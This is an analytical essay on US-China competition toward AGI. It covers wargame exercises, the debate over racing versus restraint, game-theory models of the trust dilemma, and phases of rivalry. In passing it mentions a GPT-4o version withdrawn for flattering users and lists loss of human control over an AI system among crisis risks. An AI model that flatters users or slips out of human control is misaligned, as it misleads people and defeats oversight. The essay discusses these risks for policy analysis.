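Players in other scenarios put more weight on preparation. After four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) reported that players stressed building capabilities and resilience before a crisis. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) drew similar proposals from a scenario about AI and biological weapons, including early-warning systems and closer monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread. The players' wish for more preparation is unsurprising, since each exercise put them in a crisis that had already begun.

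### What the exercises cannot show

These exercises involve few people. Girven, who works on them at RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a run, that is about 13 players per run, so Two Moonshots probably had around 80 players. RAND has since run hundreds of simulations, but running more of them doesn't by itself make the players typical of the officials who would make the decisions.

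The players also chose their own beliefs. Those who expected AGI to bring a lasting advantage may already have been more hawkish about China, and that, rather than the belief, may explain their recommendations. To test whether the belief affects recommendations, RAND would have to give randomly chosen groups different intelligence reports, for example one in which AGI is certain to bring a decisive advantage and one in which it isn't.

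Researchers have designed other games to test cause and effect. War on the Rocks describes Tantalus, a game about cyber, nuclear and conventional operations that is meant to collect data from many players. Each player picks an action before seeing the threats that other players have made, so researchers can look for changes in behaviour after a threat. The game is less realistic, because a player at a screen has less to discuss than 13 people around a table.

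Nobody in Two Moonshots played the Chinese leadership with its own information and aims, so the exercise can't show how Beijing would react to American defences, even though the worked decision depends on that reaction. The scenario also gives players a report that China has made its decision, whereas real officials would more likely have evidence of a few suspicious purchases and a disagreement among analysts. Girven describes the purpose as preparedness rather than prediction, which fairly reflects what a two-hour discussion can offer.

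Most of the published exercises are American. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France, in groups of 15 to 20, played cabinet members. The scenario was about criminals misusing AI, so the sessions don't show whether Europeans would respond to a Chinese programme less forcefully than Americans would.

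### Is a long wait more dangerous than a race?

A government that pursues both diplomacy and preparation still has to decide whether its own AI companies should speed up. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that they probably should. She thinks the main danger lies in the uncertain period before AGI, so she wants that period to be short. She expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, which would leave a lot of time for mistakes.

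Kreps also expects AGI to make crises safer once it exists. A government could use it to simulate how a blockade would affect a rival's domestic politics, or how the rival might interpret a new military doctrine. If two governments got similar forecasts, they would be less likely to misread each other. She accepts that their simulations might share flawed assumptions and that leaders could trust them too much.

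In arguing for speed, Kreps assumes that governments can see a fair amount of each other's progress through published test results, information about models and signs of how much computing power each side is using. But countries in a race have reasons to hide their progress. Kreps recognises that a country could end up worse off if it opens up and its rival doesn't, and that China might prefer secrecy.

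Her main historical example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. This example supports openness better than speed, because both superpowers already had nuclear weapons in most of those crises and were still uncertain. Satellite photographs did more to correct the mistaken belief in a missile gap than either country's progress in building missiles.

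In the same collection, Miles Brundage considers the race itself the danger. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies saying they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Brundage notes that companies used to hold some models back for many months before release, but now typically describe outside tests lasting a few days or weeks. He grants that better procedures explain some of the change. But companies have also released models with faults they could have found, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users.

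He describes four kinds of crisis that haste makes more likely: a war to stop a rival's AI, a biological or cyber attack by a small group, a loss of human control over an AI system, and a "flash war". In a flash war, two countries' automated defences might react to each other so quickly that the fighting would spread before people could step in. This resembles the stock market's flash crash of 2010, when automated trading sent prices plunging within minutes.

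Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because they expect different timetables. Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. That deadline is a year away. If he is right, the ambiguous period is nearly over and a government would gain little by shortening it, whereas if Kreps is right, a government could shorten it by ten years or more.

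Deciding whether to race also requires estimating how much risk the race itself would add. Suppose, for illustration, that each year before AGI carries a 1% chance of war through misjudgement. The risk is about 18% over 20 years and 5% over five, so a race that cut the wait from 20 years to five would reduce it by 13 percentage points. That would be worthwhile if hasty development added less than 13 points of other risks. But a race might also make each year more tense. If the yearly chance of war rose to 3%, the five-year risk would be about 14%, and the reduction would be only 4 points.

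Kreps's argument therefore works only if governments can race without becoming more afraid of each other. The transparency she recommends would help whether they raced or not, and Brundage wants much of it too. He proposes common safety standards, checks on whether companies and countries follow them, and incentives to take part.

### Can a race defeat its own purpose?

In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended building AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project. The next month, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argued that the beliefs behind such a race are also the best reasons to avoid it. The paper is about superintelligence, for which the case for racing is clearest.

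People who want to race usually believe two things. The first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and governments understand this and will act to protect themselves. Katzke and Futerman accept both beliefs for the sake of argument and find that three dangers follow:

- **War.** If China knows that an American project will leave it defenceless, it has a strong reason to attack the project before it is finished. It would hold back only if it didn't understand the danger, couldn't find the project or expected to win the race itself. The beliefs behind the race rule out ignorance, a project that size would be hard to hide, and a China that expects to win might be right.
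- **Loss of control.** An AI that could defeat the Chinese armed forces could also defeat the American ones if its makers lost control of it. A race would leave them less time to learn how to control it.
- **Concentration of power.** Even if control held, the few people who had it could dominate their own country. A race to protect democracy from China might end democracy in the United States.

This changes which game the two countries are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, whereas in a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. The table gives invented values for one country.

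| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| Its rival races alone | 0 | 0 |

The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma differ only in the value of racing alone, which falls from 4 in the first to 2 in the second once the country counts the three dangers. In the trust dilemma, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that its rival will, and inspections could raise its estimate above that level. In the prisoner's dilemma, inspections could at best prove that the rival was holding back, and the country would still gain by racing.

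Katzke and Futerman's argument is strong against anyone who holds both beliefs, but many people don't hold both. Fearon denies that AI would overcome nuclear deterrence. Officials who want a general lead in AI, for trade or ordinary military uses, are not seeking a decisive advantage, and Katzke and Futerman treat the two goals as separate. Leaders might also see power over their own country as a benefit, in which case the third danger would not deter them.

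Their optimism about verification is harder to defend. They expect that inspectors could recognise a superintelligence project because it would look very different from civilian AI and have few links to the rest of the economy. But American companies train their most advanced models in commercial data centres and sell access to the public. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in their "dead zone" for the same reason.

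*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) shows how much the result of a game depends on what its designer includes. Root starts with the United States and China playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Their economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each gains by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. Root then adds, in turn, the possibility that AGI leads to a "wonder weapon", repeated rounds, and early strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable.

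Repeated rounds often help players cooperate, because a player who cheats in one round can expect punishment in the next. But that threat is much weaker if a breakthrough might soon put the cheater beyond punishment.

Cooperation becomes possible in Root's models once they include risks that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI to others. To illustrate with the prisoner's dilemma in the table, suppose each country that races adds a 10% chance of a disaster that would lower each country's payoff by 20, an average loss of 2. If the rival holds back, a country then gets 2 from racing and 3 from holding back. If the rival races, the country gets −3 from racing and −2 from holding back, so holding back is better in either case.

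With these numbers, both countries should race if each one that races adds less than a 5% chance of disaster, and neither should if each adds more. A government that expected the race to add one percentage point to the risk each year might join if it thought it could win within a year, but not if it expected to race for ten.

Countries will act on the risk they perceive, even if the true risk is different. If the United States estimated that risk at 2% and China at 10%, the United States would race and China would hold back, and China's restraint would not change the American calculation. Another RAND model, designed to be neutral in the debate, also bases each country's choice on the advantage it expects from being first and the danger it sees in the attempt. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma.

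The players in Two Moonshots divided over the same two beliefs, which suggests that talks about the risks could affect whether countries race, even without producing any limits. If shared test results convinced both governments that the danger was above the threshold, each would have its own reason to slow down. But the results might also convince both that the danger was small. The other belief is that one country is bound to dominate after crossing some threshold. Karl Mueller warns against this belief in RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026) because it distracts governments from keeping the competition stable.

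### How the choice changes as AGI gets closer

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, by Jacob Stokes, divides future competition between the United States and China into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, only one has it, and both have it. A government's best mix of diplomacy and preparation would probably differ in each phase.

While both countries are still pursuing AGI, there is time to build defences that take years. Neither knows which will get there first, so each has some reason to accept rules that would protect the loser. The ministers are in this position, with four to seven years to go. But the evidence is also weakest at this stage, so a low probability may persuade them to wait.

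When a rival state is close to success, the evidence may be much better, but defences are worth less because there is no time to finish them. Suppose the threat is real. The loss if a government both negotiates and prepares defences has risen from 30 to 55, and the loss if it only negotiates has risen from 60 to 75, because the rival now has less reason to make concessions. Doing both is now the best choice only if the probability that the threat is real is above 33%, up from 25%. If that probability has meanwhile risen from 30% to 60%, ministers will still do both, but with an expected loss of 39. If they had begun defences in time, the expected loss at the same probability would have been 24.

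A government that has left preparation this late may turn to riskier measures. According to Il Quotidiano del Sud, Stokes considers options in rising order of danger, from diplomacy and faster American development to espionage, cyber operations and finally military strikes. He thinks strikes are the most likely to lead to a wider war, and he doubts that they would work.

Stokes also recommends rehearsing such a crisis, including when and how Washington might intervene. The advice is sensible, but the reaction to it shows how preparation can disturb diplomacy. On 4 September 2026, three weeks before the Washington summit, the South China Morning Post reported in a headline that the United States had been urged to consider military strikes to stop China from reaching AGI first. Stokes replied that analysing an option was not the same as recommending it. The summit went ahead, but a Chinese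 official who read only the headline would have had good reason to worry about what American officials were rehearsing.

If only one state has AGI, its rival can no longer prevent that but may still try to limit the advantage. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as suggesting that a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's systems through infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation, but the leader might see sabotage of its most valuable technology as the start of a war.

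Stokes is more definite about copying, and wants Washington to be ready to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, though for decades American intelligence agencies have not been organised to acquire foreign technology systematically. He argues that a country with AGI would have to apply it successfully before gaining wealth or military power, which might sometimes prove unworkable. The country behind could use that time to protect its networks, while the leader would have the most to offer in talks because it could share the benefits or show restraint.

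Once both rivals have AGI, neither can gain much by trying to deny it to the other. Diplomacy could then concentrate on accidents, as it did between the nuclear superpowers after the Cuban missile crisis. Each would want the other's systems to stay under control and would need a way to explain an incident quickly. Both would still need defences, since an agreement on accidents would not prevent deliberate attacks.

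Stokes warns that these phases may blur together if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe it. In the second turn of Two Moonshots, for example, the United States has AGI and China doesn't if the company's claim to have reached it is true, but both countries are still pursuing it if the claim is false.

The ministers would do better to tie their decisions to particular abilities than to phases. They could start surveying the power grid now, pay for the next stage of repairs when any model completes a realistic attack on a test grid, and seek an urgent meeting with the rival if one of its models passes the same test. Their own testers could check whether each condition had been met, and the government would not have to decide whether AGI had arrived.
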